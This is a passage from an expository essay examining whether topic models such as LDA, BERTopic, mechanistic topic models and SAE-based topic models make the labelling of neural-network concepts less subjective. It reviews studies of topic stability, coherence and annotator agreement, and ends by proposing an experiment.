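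With real text, nobody knows the true topics or even how many there are. Steyvers and Griffiths warn that a model with too few topics will produce very broad ones, while a model with too many will pick out odd combinations of words. Researchers can choose the number by testing how well each model predicts documents it wasn't trained on. But Zhao, Phung and colleagues point out in *Topic Modelling Meets Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with people's judgements of topic quality, and sometimes has a slightly negative correlation. Researchers therefore also measure coherence, which is how closely a topic's top words are related, and diversity, which is how little the topics overlap.

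The random start can affect the topics too. Steyvers and Griffiths fitted 100 topics to the educational passages twice and matched the topics from the two runs. Many pairs were similar. In the worst-matched pair, both topics were about money, but one had words such as "gold", "poor" and "rich" while the other had words such as "pay", "income" and "tax".

### Factorisation and clustering

LDA can also be written as a matrix factorisation, much like the extraction methods that produce concepts. Let C be a table of word frequencies with one row per word and one column per document. A topic model approximates it as

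C ≈ ΦΘ

Each column of Φ is one topic's word probabilities, and each column of Θ is one document's mix of topics. SVD can put negative numbers in these tables, which are hard to read as amounts of a topic. NMF allows only non-negative numbers, so each document becomes a sum of topics. LDA also requires the numbers in each column to add up to 1, and its smoothing constants affect which topics and mixes are likely. CRAFT's use of NMF on image activations is therefore close to topic modelling, except that its "topics" are directions instead of lists of words.

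Newer methods often cluster embeddings instead. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes a popular one:

1. Turn each document into an embedding with a language model such as SBERT.
2. Compress the embeddings into fewer dimensions, because distances become less informative when there are many.
3. Group nearby documents into clusters, leaving out those that don't fit anywhere.
4. Treat each cluster as one long document and find its most distinctive words.

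The last step gives word t in cluster c the weight

tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

where tf(t, c) is how often the word occurs in the cluster, tf(t) is how often it occurs in all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose clusters contain 1,000 words on average. In one of them, "photo" occurs 80 times and "wheel" occurs 50 times, but "photo" occurs 1,000 times in all clusters and "wheel" only 60 times. The weights (using natural logarithms) are about 55 for "photo" and 144 for "wheel", so "wheel" comes out well ahead.

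BERTopic assumes that documents on the same topic have similar embeddings. It gives each document at most one topic, which Grootendorst lists as a weakness. Splitting documents into sentences helps, but even a sentence can be about two things. Documents that fit no topic can also be a large share of the collection. For example, Stanik and colleagues' topics left out 77% of the tweets.

In Grootendorst's tests, BERTopic had an average coherence of 0.166 on posts from online newsgroups, compared with 0.058 for LDA, on a scale from −1 to 1. BERTopic also did better on Donald Trump's tweets (0.066 against −0.011). Grootendorst warns that coherence is only a proxy for a judgement that may vary between users.

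### What to use as documents and words

The table shows four ways to apply these methods to concepts.

| Material | Document | Words | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | One text or caption, or all those for one concept | Ordinary words | Themes in the examples |
| People's labels and rationales | One label, or everything people wrote about one concept | Ordinary words | Groups of related labels |
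| SAE features in place of words (mechanistic topic models) | One text | Features active in the text | Groups of features that occur together |
| Merged SAE features (SAE-TM) | One text or image, as an embedding | None to train the SAE, ordinary words to interpret it | Groups of features, each with a word list |

When a topic model is run on captions of activating examples, what the topics describe depends on what counts as a document. If each caption for a single concept is a separate document, the topics divide that concept's examples into groups. For the concept that responded to both police vans and dogs, LDA might find one topic with "van" and "police" and another with "dog" and "fur". If each document combines all the captions for one concept, and the collection covers many concepts, the topics are themes that several concepts share.

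Captions usually mention more than the concept, though. The captions for a wheel concept would often include "road", "car" and "street", and LDA has no way to identify which words describe the part of the image that activated the concept. BERTopic's weighting removes words that are common everywhere, but not words that regularly accompany wheels. Captioning only the active part of the image would probably help.

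A clear theme also wouldn't prove that the concept is meaningful. In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns in the top sentences for most random directions in BERT, and a topic model might well do the same. Running the topic model on some random directions as well would provide a comparison.

### The trouble with one-word labels

People's labels seem a more natural input if the goal is to find what labellers have in common. But LDA learns that two words are related only when they occur in the same documents, and many labels are only one or two words long.

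Suppose people write 100 one-word labels, 25 each of "wheel", "tyre", "paw" and "fur", and a researcher fits LDA with two topics, treating each label as a document. Each document has only one word, so when the algorithm updates that word's topic, the second fraction in the formula is (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 1/2 for both topics. The choice of topic then depends on the first fraction, which uses only the number of other occurrences of the same word in each topic and the size of that topic. "Wheel" and "tyre" never occur in the same document, so the algorithm has no evidence that they belong together.

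More labels won't settle which words belong in the same topic. One possible solution puts "wheel" and "tyre" in one topic and "paw" and "fur" in the other. Another puts "wheel" with "paw" and "tyre" with "fur". Both predict that each word will make up 25% of the labels, so they fit the data equally well. The smoothing constants don't favour either solution because they treat all words alike.

The simplest fix is to pool all the labels people wrote for a concept into one document. Suppose four people called a concept "wheel" and one called it "tyre". If all four occurrences of "wheel" are assigned to topic 1, the second fraction for "tyre" is now 5/6 for topic 1 and 1/6 for topic 2. If "tyre" is equally typical of both topics so far, it has an 83% chance of being assigned to topic 1 too.

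Pooling the labels for a concept into one document assumes that their words belong to the same theme. This is reasonable for "wheel" and "tyre". But one person read the Senate topic as religious freedom and another read it as the Spanish-American War, and pooling would put "religious" and "war" in the same document as if they were synonyms. So the method partly assumes the agreement it is meant to find. LDA could still separate the two readings if other concepts had labels about religion but not war, or the reverse. It can also give one document two topics, which would be useful if a concept were polysemantic and each labeller had described a different part of it.

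Pooling would also turn the 180 labels that Hingmire and colleagues collected into only 15 documents, one for each topic they showed people, which is very little data for LDA. These documents would still be short, and Steyvers and Griffiths warn that a short document's mix of topics can depend heavily on the chance assignment of a few words. They recommend averaging results over several samples from the algorithm.

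Adding people's rationales would give the model more text. If someone labels a concept "Operating Systems" and explains that the words "lock" and "thread" reminded them of a course, the explanation adds some useful co-occurrences. Using rationales this way relies on people with similar ideas explaining them in similar words. Unless the researcher removes words such as "because" and "probably", the model may also produce topics that reflect how people write explanations.

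Another fix is to use embeddings, which place "wheel" and "tyre" close together because people use them in similar ways in other texts. BERTopic could then group them even if each label were a separate document. This assumes that the embedding model's measure of similarity suits the labels. If the model places "wheel" closer to "car" than to "tyre", the clusters will reflect that. Unlike pooling, this method ignores which concept each label describes, so it would group two people's "wheel" labels even if they were looking at different concepts.

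In *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models*, Mondal, Garodia and colleagues (2024) used embeddings in this way, although language models wrote the labels. They asked two language models to list short descriptors for Amazon product reviews, used SBERT to group similar descriptors, and named about two dozen groups by hand. The "Color" group included "hue", "blue" and "pink color". The "Sound" group included "audible" and "loud noise", but also "sounds and looks great", which is partly about appearance.

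They then connected these names to neurons in BERT. A language model decided which names applied to each of about 87,000 reviews, and they gave each neuron the names most common among the 1% of reviews that activated it most strongly. In an evaluation by human annotators and language models, 75% of the neurons' top two names were correct. Results from two separate halves of the reviews overlapped by 95%. The overlap is good evidence that the assignments are consistent, but both halves used the same list of names, so it doesn't show whether another researcher would have named the groups the same way.

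### SAE features in place of words

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, replaced the words themselves. Their mechanistic topic models describe a text by the SAE features it activates, in four steps:

1. Run the text through Gemma 2 9B and use an existing SAE with about 16,000 features to find which features are active on each token.
2. Count a feature as present on a token only if its strength is above the 80th percentile of that feature's usual non-zero values.
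3. Remove features that a language model judges to be spurious or irrelevant to topics, such as those for low-level grammar.
4. Fit a topic model to the remaining counts.

A feature that is strongly active on six tokens of a poem therefore counts like a word that occurs six times.

Three topic models look for themes using SAE features. mLDA, the mechanistic version of LDA, treats features as words, so each topic is a list of feature probabilities. In mETM, each topic is a point in Gemma's activation space, and the SAE's encoder helps determine how likely each feature is under that topic. mBERTopic combines the directions of each text's features into one embedding, then clusters the embeddings as BERTopic does.

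A language model had already written a short description of each feature from examples that activate it. To describe a topic, Zheng and colleagues either listed the descriptions of its top features or had a language model summarise them in one sentence. For example, one topic from Wikipedia articles was summarised as being about achievements and statistics in college and professional sport. The same summarising step works on ordinary word lists, which allows a fairer comparison with older topic models.

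mLDA's topics can be more specific than LDA's, which are based on words. For Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America", both models found a religious topic. LDA's other two topics were broad poetic themes, while mLDA found one about history and civic life and another about race and cultural identity.

Features in the same topic can have different meanings. In a topic from summaries of US bills, the top features were about immigration status, government regulations and labour conditions. These subjects often occur together in bills, but they need different labels. Mechanistic topic models therefore don't determine what to call an individual feature. They rely on its existing description, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate descriptions can make the topics worse.

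To evaluate the topics, they developed a test called topic judge. A language model, GPT-4.1, sees a document and the main topics that two topic models assigned to it, and chooses the set that describes the document better. The researchers ran 100 such comparisons for each pair of models on each of eight text collections, then converted the results to Elo scores like those used in chess. If two models have scores E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

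1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A mechanistic topic model had the highest score in 14 of 16 tests, and the mechanistic versions beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. Their advantage was largest for poems, creative writing and short Reddit comments, at 195 points on average. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The main exception was the bills, where all three word-based models won when the judge saw lists, probably because precise keywords described the bills better than the features' vaguer descriptions.

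On average across the published scores, mLDA leads LDA by about 81 points with lists and 95 points with one-sentence summaries, so the readability of phrases compared with lists of words doesn't explain the difference. In a study with 68 people, the language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.95 with theirs, which supports the model's judgements. The study covered only two of the eight collections.

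Results on more traditional measures were mixed. In an intrusion test with six items per trial, GPT-4.1 was right 80% of the time with mLDA's topics and 56% with LDA's for Reddit comments, and 73% and 55% for poems. But when it rated how closely the top items were related, ordinary BERTopic did better than any of the mechanistic models on several standard collections. With mechanistic topics, GPT-4.1 sees the features' descriptions, so these tests partly measure how good the descriptions are.

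Zheng and colleagues also checked whether mLDA's topics were just LDA's topics described differently. They compared how strongly each topic applied to each document. On bills and Wikipedia articles, over 70% of mLDA topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with an LDA topic. On poems and Reddit comments, hardly any did, so at least on those collections mLDA's topics were mostly different from LDA's.

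### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Zheng and colleagues give SAE features to a separate topic model. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that an SAE is already a topic model. They start by adapting LDA's story from words to embeddings. Their continuous topic model generates a document's embedding as follows:

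1. Choose a mix of topics, as in LDA.
2. Choose how many contributions the embedding will have, just as LDA can choose the number of words.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic from the mix, then draw a direction close to that topic's typical direction and a strength.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results and add some random noise.

The main differences from LDA are that directions replace words and that each contribution has a strength. Three assumptions then lead to the SAE's training objective:

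- There are very many contributions, but each is so small that their total remains finite.
- All the contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction.
- Once the mix is fixed, the total strength of one topic is independent of the others.

Under these assumptions, an embedding D is approximately Wa, where each column of W is a topic's direction and each number in a is that topic's total strength. Finding the most probable strengths for a given embedding means minimising

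‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + γ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K)

with no negative strengths allowed. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, scaled by the variance of the noise, σ². The second is a penalty on active features, which comes from assuming that large total strengths are rare, and γ controls how rare. This is the objective of an SAE with a penalty on its features, with topics playing the role of features. For TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features, Girrbach and Akata get a similar but more approximate result.

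One step in the derivation looks loose. It involves κ, a number that determines how much total strength a document is likely to have. κ has to be large for the strengths in an embedding to closely reflect the document's chosen mix, but Girrbach and Akata then set it to 1 to get this exact penalty. The final objective is still the right one for a simple topic model with directions in place of words, but its connection to the original account, with its many small contributions, is weaker than their argument makes it seem.

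If they are right, a feature is one part of a document's theme rather than a mechanism that researchers can adjust in isolation. Zheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They added a direction to Gemma's activations to make it write about a topic, and a direction built from all the topic's features had a larger effect than one built from only the top one, five or ten.

### From features to word lists

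An SAE's features don't come with words attached, and there are far more features than the number of topics most people want. Girrbach and Akata's method, SAE-TM, adds two steps after training to deal with both problems.

The first step learns a word-emission matrix, B, which gives the probability of each word for each feature. It treats the probability of seeing word w in a document as

P(w) = 0.3 × P₀(w) + 0.7 × (θ₁B₁w + θ₂B₂w + …)

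P₀(w) is how common the word is in general, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are each feature's share of the document's total activity. The background term accounts for words that are common everywhere, so the features don't have to. Suppose 60% of an image's activity comes from a feature that gives "wheel" a probability of 0.10, 40% comes from one that gives it 0.01, and the word's background probability is 0.001. "Wheel" should then make up about 4.5% of the caption's words. The algorithm adjusts B to make the words in all the documents or captions as likely as possible, with more weight on rarer words.

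The second step merges the features into broader topics. For each feature, it takes the smallest set of words that covers 90% of the probability and computes a weighted average of their embeddings. It then uses k-means clustering to sort the features into topics, giving frequently active features more influence. Each topic's word list is a weighted average of its features' lists. Researchers choose the number of topics and can change it without retraining the SAE.

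This approach would probably merge a feature for "wheel" with one for "tyre", even if the two words never occurred in the same caption, because their word embeddings are close. BERTopic also groups items by their embeddings.

Girrbach and Akata compared SAE-TM with eight neural topic models on five text collections and three image collections. The language model Phi-4 tried to find the intruder among six words. It also rated how closely related each topic's top 20 words were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the intruder accuracy followed by the rating for SAE-TM and four of the other models.

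| Method | Text, 50 topics | Text, 500 topics | Images, 50 topics | Images, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TM | 54%, 77 | 40%, 71 | 43%, 85 | 37%, 84 |
| AVITM | 39%, 69 | 31%, 60 | 31%, 79 | 28%, 74 |
| CombinedTM | 41%, 70 | 32%, 51 | 42%, 79 | 20%, 27 |
| FASTopic | 32%, 56 | 28%, 51 | 34%, 70 | 31%, 67 |
| TSCTM | 45%, 70 | 22%, 18 | 41%, 80 | 25%, 40 |

SAE-TM had the highest scores in every column, and its lead over CombinedTM and TSCTM in the ratings was much larger with 500 topics than with 50. The intruder results were less consistent. On text, SAE-TM's lead over CombinedTM shrank from 13 points to 9. Guessing would find the intruder 17% of the time, so SAE-TM's best accuracy of 54% is only 0.45 after correcting for chance. On images, its topics were also less diverse than those of several other models.

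The merging step probably contributes to the high coherence, because it groups features whose words have similar embeddings and so should produce lists of related words. Such lists are useful for readers, but the merging makes coherence weaker evidence that the SAE found better themes. The comparison also left out BERTopic, because it gives each document only one topic, and didn't include the original version of LDA.

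The results don't show how the method would handle short labels, either. Girrbach and Akata removed tweets with fewer than seven reasonably common content words, so that each one left had enough content for a topic. This reduced the collection from over three million tweets to about 1.2 million. Few one- or two-word labels would have passed the same filter, even if the answers of several people had been pooled.

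### The topic still needs a label

None of these methods produces a label by itself. LDA and SAE-TM produce weighted lists of words. BERTopic produces clusters of documents with a word list for each, and mechanistic topic models produce lists of features that already have descriptions. A person or program still has to identify what the items have in common.

In the educational passages, one LDA topic began with "mind", "thought", "remember", "memory" and "thinking". Steyvers and Griffiths describe it as being about memory and the mind, but another reader might reasonably call it "thinking". When Girrbach and Akata compared large image collections with SAE-TM, they used Phi-4 to name each topic from its top 20 words, which produced names such as "Fluffy Animals" and "Urban Environment".

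Using the most probable word as the label would avoid the decision, but that word can be misleading. The most probable words in another topic from the educational passages were "play", "ball" and "game". If the label were "play", readers could easily think the topic was about theatre. "Play" was also among the top words of two other topics, one about music and one about literature.

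## Whether topic models remove the subjectivity

The idea that a topic model removes the subjectivity from labelling combines four claims:

- The grouping is repeatable, so another run would produce the same topics.
- Each topic matches something that people see as one theme.
- People agree more on the labels than they would have without the topic model.
- The label they agree on is true of the neural network.

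A method could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it could produce the same muddled topics every time, or lead everyone to the same wrong label. Most of the evidence is about repeatability and fit with human themes, and nearly all of it comes from ordinary text rather than from concepts inside a neural network.

### Does another run produce the same topics?

Repeatability depends heavily on the topic model. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, compared LDA with four neural topic models (which use neural networks to infer the topics) on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills. They ran each model ten times, with different settings, on each of 16 combinations of collection, vocabulary size and number of topics. They matched the topics from every pair of runs one to one and measured how far the ranked word lists differed, from 0 (identical)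 to 1 (no overlap), giving the top words the most weight. LDA's average distance was between 0.22 and 0.41, while the neural models' averages ranged from 0.38 to 0.84.

One topic about storms illustrates these distances. In LDA's most deviant run, the list still began with "tropical", "storm", "depression" and "hurricane". In the most deviant run of a neural model called D-VAE, the list included "extratropical", "dvorak" and "southwestward". A meteorologist might label both lists "tropical storms", but most people would struggle with the second. So unstable words don't always change the label, but they can make a topic harder for non-experts to label.

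Preprocessing matters too. With 25 topics on the bills, enlarging the vocabulary from 5,000 to 15,000 words raised the distance for another neural model from 0.63 to 0.82, but raised LDA's only from 0.27 to 0.29. Keeping good default settings fixed made the neural models more stable, although LDA was still more stable in most cases.

Results for other methods vary. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard implementations often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. This index measures how often two runs agree on whether a pair of documents belongs in the same group, corrected for chance (1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance). The paper promotes a rival method, so its authors had some incentive to stress the problem. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) found consistently high stability for NMF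 across random starts, even with more than 25 topics.

The COVID-19 study also shows that the number of topics can be a subjective choice even when the model is stable. The researchers used 20 topics, but with 40 they found separate topics for sleep problems, stroke and stem cells, so someone still has to decide whether stroke deserves its own topic.

Some researchers hope to choose the number of topics by checking how stable the results are. *Determination of the Number of Topics Intrinsically* (2024) explains that a wrong number forces the model to merge or split groups arbitrarily, so the results will change from run to run. This works some of the time. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) fitted LDA to posts from 20 online newsgroups, 50 times for each number of topics from 13 to 28. The topics' top ten words were most stable at around 20 topics,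 which matches the number of newsgroups. But the full word probabilities were most stable at 13, and coherence was highest above 20, so researchers who use this approach still have to decide which measure to use.

The effect of the random seed on LDA also depends on what researchers compare. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) compared the overall structure of meaning that each run produced, and found that the seed mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200. In the 2022 study by Hoyle and colleagues, LDA's word lists became less stable as the number of topics grew. On the bills with the smaller vocabulary, instability rose from 0.27 with 25 topics to 0.41 with 200. Both results could be right if individual topics change between runs while the overall structure stays much the same. The word lists are more relevant to labelling, because people read those.

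Researchers often combine measures with their own judgement. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) checked each topic against runs with five other seeds and used stability and coherence to narrow down the settings. It then chose the number of topics that suited its analysis after inspecting them. A second team could follow this sensible procedure carefully and still end up with different topics.

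### Repeatable topics can still be wrong

Magsarjav and colleagues also tested LDA on simulated text, where they knew the right answer. They generated 50 collections from the same ten topics and fitted LDA 50 times to each. For each collection, they calculated the mean similarity m between matched topics and its variance v, and defined instability as the average of

√((m − 1)² + v²)

The variance has little effect on this measure. For example, if the mean similarity is 0.8 and the variance is 0.01, instability is 0.2002, almost exactly 1 − 0.8.

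They measured instability by comparing runs with each other and with the true topics. LDA's topics were generally more similar to each other across runs than to the true topics. The exception was a set of topics with no words in common, for which LDA recovered the top ten words almost perfectly. Labels for a neural network's concepts are probably closer to the harder case, where topics share words, since "round" or "striped" could apply to many concepts.

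Korenčić, Ristov and colleagues (2021), in *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models*, measured how many known topics a model could find in real text, using political news and texts about microorganisms. They took the known topics from earlier topic-modelling studies in which people had removed the bad ones, so topic models should have been able to find them. Even so, the best models found only 64% of the news topics and 44% of the biological ones. More stable models didn't find more of them. Models with few topics found only the most common ones, so a small set of topics may leave out rare themes.

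### Do people see each topic as one theme?

Statistical fit is a poor guide to whether people will find topics coherent. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues compared how well topic models predicted unseen text with how well people did on intrusion tests. Hoyle and colleagues recount in their 2022 study that the models that predicted text better tended to have topics that people found less coherent.

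The most popular automatic score for coherence is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two of a topic's top words occur together than chance would predict:

NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

If two words each occur in 10% of passages and occur together in 5%, their NPMI is 0.54. If they occur together in only 1%, the rate expected by chance, their NPMI is 0.

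NPMI correlated with people's preferences when Jey Han Lau and colleagues introduced it for topic models in 2014. But a 2021 study led by Alexander Hoyle pointed out that nobody had validated it for neural topic models, and found that it exaggerated the differences between models. NPMI can also give vague topics high scores, because a broad topic can have closely related top words even if it combines several themes. In the simulations by Magsarjav and colleagues, it generally favoured fewer than the true ten topics when the topics overlapped.

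Comparing topics with categories that people have already assigned avoids these scores. LDA matched such categories most consistently in the 2022 study, but its adjusted Rand index against the most detailed ones was only 0.22 to 0.37. Some mismatch was inevitable, because the study compared 25 to 200 topics with 114 categories of bills and 279 categories of Wikipedia articles.

In *PROXANN* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), each annotator saw 15 keywords and seven documents from one topic and wrote a label for it. They then rated how well seven other documents fitted their label, from 1 to 5. The study covered eight topics from each of three topic models on each of two document collections, and kept at least three annotators per topic. It repeated the task with six groups of articles from Wikipedia's own categories as a reference. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the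 ratings.

| Source of the topics | Wikipedia articles | US bills |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| CTM (a neural topic model) | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Wikipedia's own categories | 0.80 | – |

This is a good way to measure agreement because differences in wording don't matter. For one topic, the labels included "Professional baseball players" and "American professional baseball players". If the people who wrote them accept the same documents, they agree.

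People agreed reasonably well about LDA's Wikipedia topics, but much less about any model's topics from the bills. The researchers found that topics with low agreement tended to be too broad or to mix several themes. They argue that low agreement probably reflects poor topics, since people could do the task with Wikipedia's own categories. This is less certain for the bills, because the study had no reference groups of bills and legal language may have been part of the problem. The differences between topic models are also uncertain with only eight topics each, and the researchers advise against using alpha to rank the models.

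They also gave the task to language models, because studies with people are expensive. On individual documents, the best ones had a 57% chance of doing at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator for Wikipedia, and 67% for the bills. For a small Llama model, the figures were 22% and 30%. The best language model's rankings of topics by quality had a correlation with people's rankings of 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.34 for the bills, compared with −0.15 and 0.01 for NPMI. Language models therefore seem a better substitute for people than NPMI. But the researchers acknowledge that each one stands in for a single annotator, so its ratings don't show whether several people would disagree.

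### Do people agree more on the labels?

*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) reports unusually detailed counts of how often people chose the same label. The researchers fitted LDA to 102,998 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose 70 clusters, although a measure of fit suggested about 40, because several of the 40 were uninformative and contained more than 15% of the posts each.

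Six of the paper's authors took part in naming the clusters, with three working independently on each one. They saw a cluster's top ten words, its three most typical posts and three random ones, and wrote a name of one or two words. The 70 clusters fell into four groups:

- For 17 clusters (24%), all three people wrote exactly the same name.
- For 41 (59%), the names differed in wording but had very similar meanings.
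- For 9 (13%), the names differed enough to need discussion.
- For 3 (4%), there was no agreement even after discussion.

Several clusters ended up with the same name, including five called "family", so the researchers merged the 67 named clusters into 47 topics.

Agreement was high for free naming. Any two annotators must have used the same name for at least 24% of the clusters, whereas Furnas and colleagues found that two people spontaneously chose the same word less than 20% of the time. But the annotators were colleagues on the same project, and themes such as pets and shopping have obvious names. The count of 41 also depends on treating some differences in meaning as differences in wording. For one cluster, the researchers chose "babies" over "pregnancy", but a post about a crying baby on a plane fits only "babies".

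Nguyen and colleagues then asked 285 people to check the names. Participants read a post and ticked any of its four most probable topics that described it, or "None of the above". On new posts, 81.9% of answers included at least one of the top two topics, but people ticked 1.75 topics on average, and random ticking at that rate would have produced a figure of up to 75%. A version with two random topics among the four options gave stronger evidence. In that version, 88.4% of answers included one of the top two, against at most 64% for random ticking, and people ticked each random topic only about 8% of the time. The names clearly described the posts, though participants were again asked only to endorse labels, not to produce them.

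This study doesn't show whether LDA made people agree more, because nobody labelled the posts without it. Gillings and Jaworska (2025), in *How humans and machines identify discourse topics*, came closer to such a comparison. They ran LDA on ten corporate sustainability reports, about 98,000 words in all, to produce ten lists of ten words. Two analysts worked independently under each of four conditions. The researchers scored each pair of labels from 1 (the same or almost the same) to 3 (quite or completely different).

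| Condition | Material | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | The word lists | 1.3 |
| People reading the lists | The word lists | 1.7 |
| People checking words in context | The word lists, plus up to 100 lines of text for each word | 2.2 |
| People reading closely | The full reports, without the word lists | 1.8 |

People who labelled LDA's topics agreed about as well as people who had never seen them. The difference between 1.7 and 1.8 is one point on one topic. The close readers also had to decide what the topics were, which should have made agreement harder, but the researchers could line up the close readers' two lists to bring out the similarities. There were only two people per condition, so one analyst's habits could also have changed any of these averages.

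The score of 2.2 is the most surprising because the analysts with more context agreed less. Many people who labelled topics for Hingmire and colleagues wanted to see the documents, and it seems reasonable to expect more evidence to increase agreement. For the list that began with "food" and "nestlé", one analyst wrote "Corporate ethics" and the other "Corporate practices". Their text samples may have differed slightly, and a few words belonged to more than one topic, but Gillings and Jaworska doubt that either problem had much effect. People who see only a word list may agree more partly because they have less information to interpret differently.

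Both close readers also identified diversity as a topic, but it didn't appear in any of the labels based on LDA's lists. LDA can miss a subject that a company mentions only briefly but readers consider important. The two language models agreed most closely, but 8 of their 20 labels contained "sustainable" or "sustainability", words that don't help much to tell sustainability reports apart.

Experts can also differ when they turn clusters into themes. In *Interactive Concept Learning for Uncovering Latent Themes in Large Text Collections*, Pacheco, Islam and colleagues (2023) gave two groups of three experts the same 85,000 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The groups started from clusters of embeddings instead of LDA topics, and could split them, search for similar tweets and name any themes they found. After two one-hour sessions, one group had 16 themes and the other had 14.

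Some of the themes matched almost word for word. Both groups named one "Vax Lessens Symptoms", and "Got The Vax" in one group matched "I Got My Vax" in the other. One group had a single theme called "Vax Personal Choice", while the other separated choices about vaccination from tweets that used vaccines as an analogy for other issues, such as abortion. "Reasons the US Lags On Vax" overlapped with three of the other group's themes, including bad government policies and unjustified fear of vaccines. The experts saw many of the same things in the tweets but grouped them differently, much like the annotators who divided birds into "eye" and "head".

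Pacheco and colleagues also compared experts' themes with LDA's topics, using tweets about immigration. They measured overlap by dividing the number of tweets shared by a theme and a topic by the size of the smaller one, so a value of 1 would mean that one contained the other. With one version of LDA, the highest value was only 0.35. For instance, the experts' theme about Donald Trump's policies overlapped with separate topics about workers, the border and families, so anyone who wanted a single "Trump policy" label would have to merge topics first.

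### Is the agreed label true of the model?

High agreement suggests that a label is right only if the labellers' mistakes are independent. If they all see the same incomplete evidence, they can make the same mistake, and a topic model will return it as a clear theme. Adding more labellers would make the theme clearer but no more accurate. Suppose 50 people label BERT's neuron 221 after seeing only its top sentences from Wikipedia. Most would probably write something about historical events, and a topic model would return that theme, even though the neuron's top sentences from Quora are about the meaning of songs.

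People can also share a bias about what matters. In Müller's railway experiment, most labels for the irrelevant concepts left out the surface feature that the images shared, such as blue jeans. A topic model fitted to those labels could easily produce a main topic about people, and the blue jeans would look like noise.

The same process can remove a correct label that only a few people gave. In an invented example, a concept is active on 100 image patches, of which 60 show wheels, 35 show other round things, such as plates and clocks, and 5 show nothing round. The strongest examples are all wheels, so eight people write "wheel", while two notice something more general and write "round thing".

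| Label | Labellers | Patches that fit | Of these, concept active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 8 | 70 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Round thing | 2 | 115 | 95 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The minority label, "round", predicts the concept much better. A majority vote would discard it, and so would a person who named the topic after its most common word. LDA's output would still include it further down the list, where a careful reader might notice it.

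Polysemantic concepts are harder still, because even if LDA separates the police vans from the dogs, a researcher who wants a single label has to choose one topic or find a phrase vague enough to cover both. If everything written about such a concept went into one document, BERTopic would give it at most one topic.

Even a concept with one clear meaning can lose detail when a topic model groups it with others. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) observes that standard clustering often stops at broad topics such as "Politics" or "Arts". The paper instead used a language model to label SAE features one by one and got labels such as "Critical Reception of Media", where a broader approach might have produced "Reviews". If a topic model merged that feature with others about reviews, the shared label would fit the group but leave out what is specific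 to the feature.

However people arrive at an agreed label, researchers should test it against the concept's activity on new inputs, including weak examples and near misses.

### What a topic model adds

Topic models still involve subjective choices, but they make many of them easier to inspect. A researcher can publish the documents, the number of topics, the seed and the word lists, and a critic can change one of these and check whether the conclusion still holds. Nobody can rerun a labeller's first impression this way. The benefit depends on researchers doing these checks, and Hoyle and colleagues found that none of the 35 papers they looked at, all proposing new neural topic models, had compared the stability of the topics.

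Repeated runs can also improve the topics. In the same study, the researchers combined ten runs by clustering similar topics and averaging each cluster. The combined topics matched human categories better than the median single run in 97% of comparisons, and always better than the worst run. This is probably worth doing before labelling topics, since it takes only computing time.

The most obvious gain from topic models is scale. Nguyen and colleagues named 70 clusters, and the resulting topics covered 93.5% of more than 100,000 posts. For concepts, a topic model could use captions for thousands of activating examples, including weak ones, while a typical labeller sees about ten. It might reveal a second theme in BERT's neuron 221 that no one had seen in the top sentences from a single collection. Supplying labellers with this kind of evidence seems a better use for a topic model than deciding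 which of them is right.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that labels the same model concepts with and without a topic model and compares the results. Girrbach and Akata and Zheng and colleagues come close, since they build topics from SAE features, but they mainly compare topic models with each other. The experiment wouldn't be very difficult:

1. Choose about 155 concepts from one neural network. Include some polysemantic ones, some random directions, and some output neurons whose meaning is known, such as a classifier's neuron for "zebra".
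2. Give every concept to two separate panels of five people. Everyone sees the same examples of a concept, both strong and weak, and writes a label and a sentence explaining it.
3. Reduce each panel's labels to one final label per concept by majority vote, using a written rule for synonyms.
4. Do the same with embedding clustering, keeping the label nearest the centre of the largest cluster.
5. Do the same with a topic model, treating everything a panel wrote about one concept as one document. A different person for each panel then names each concept's main topic.
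6. Compare the two panels' final labels for each method, and test every label against the concept's activity on new inputs.

The two panels are essential because any of these methods turns five labels into one, which removes any disagreement within a panel. Comparing the panels' labels shows whether a second group of people using the same method would arrive at the same label. To avoid penalising synonyms, raters could apply both labels to the same new inputs, as the annotators for *PROXANN* did with their own labels. The researchers should also fix the number of topics in advance and repeat the topic model with several seeds.

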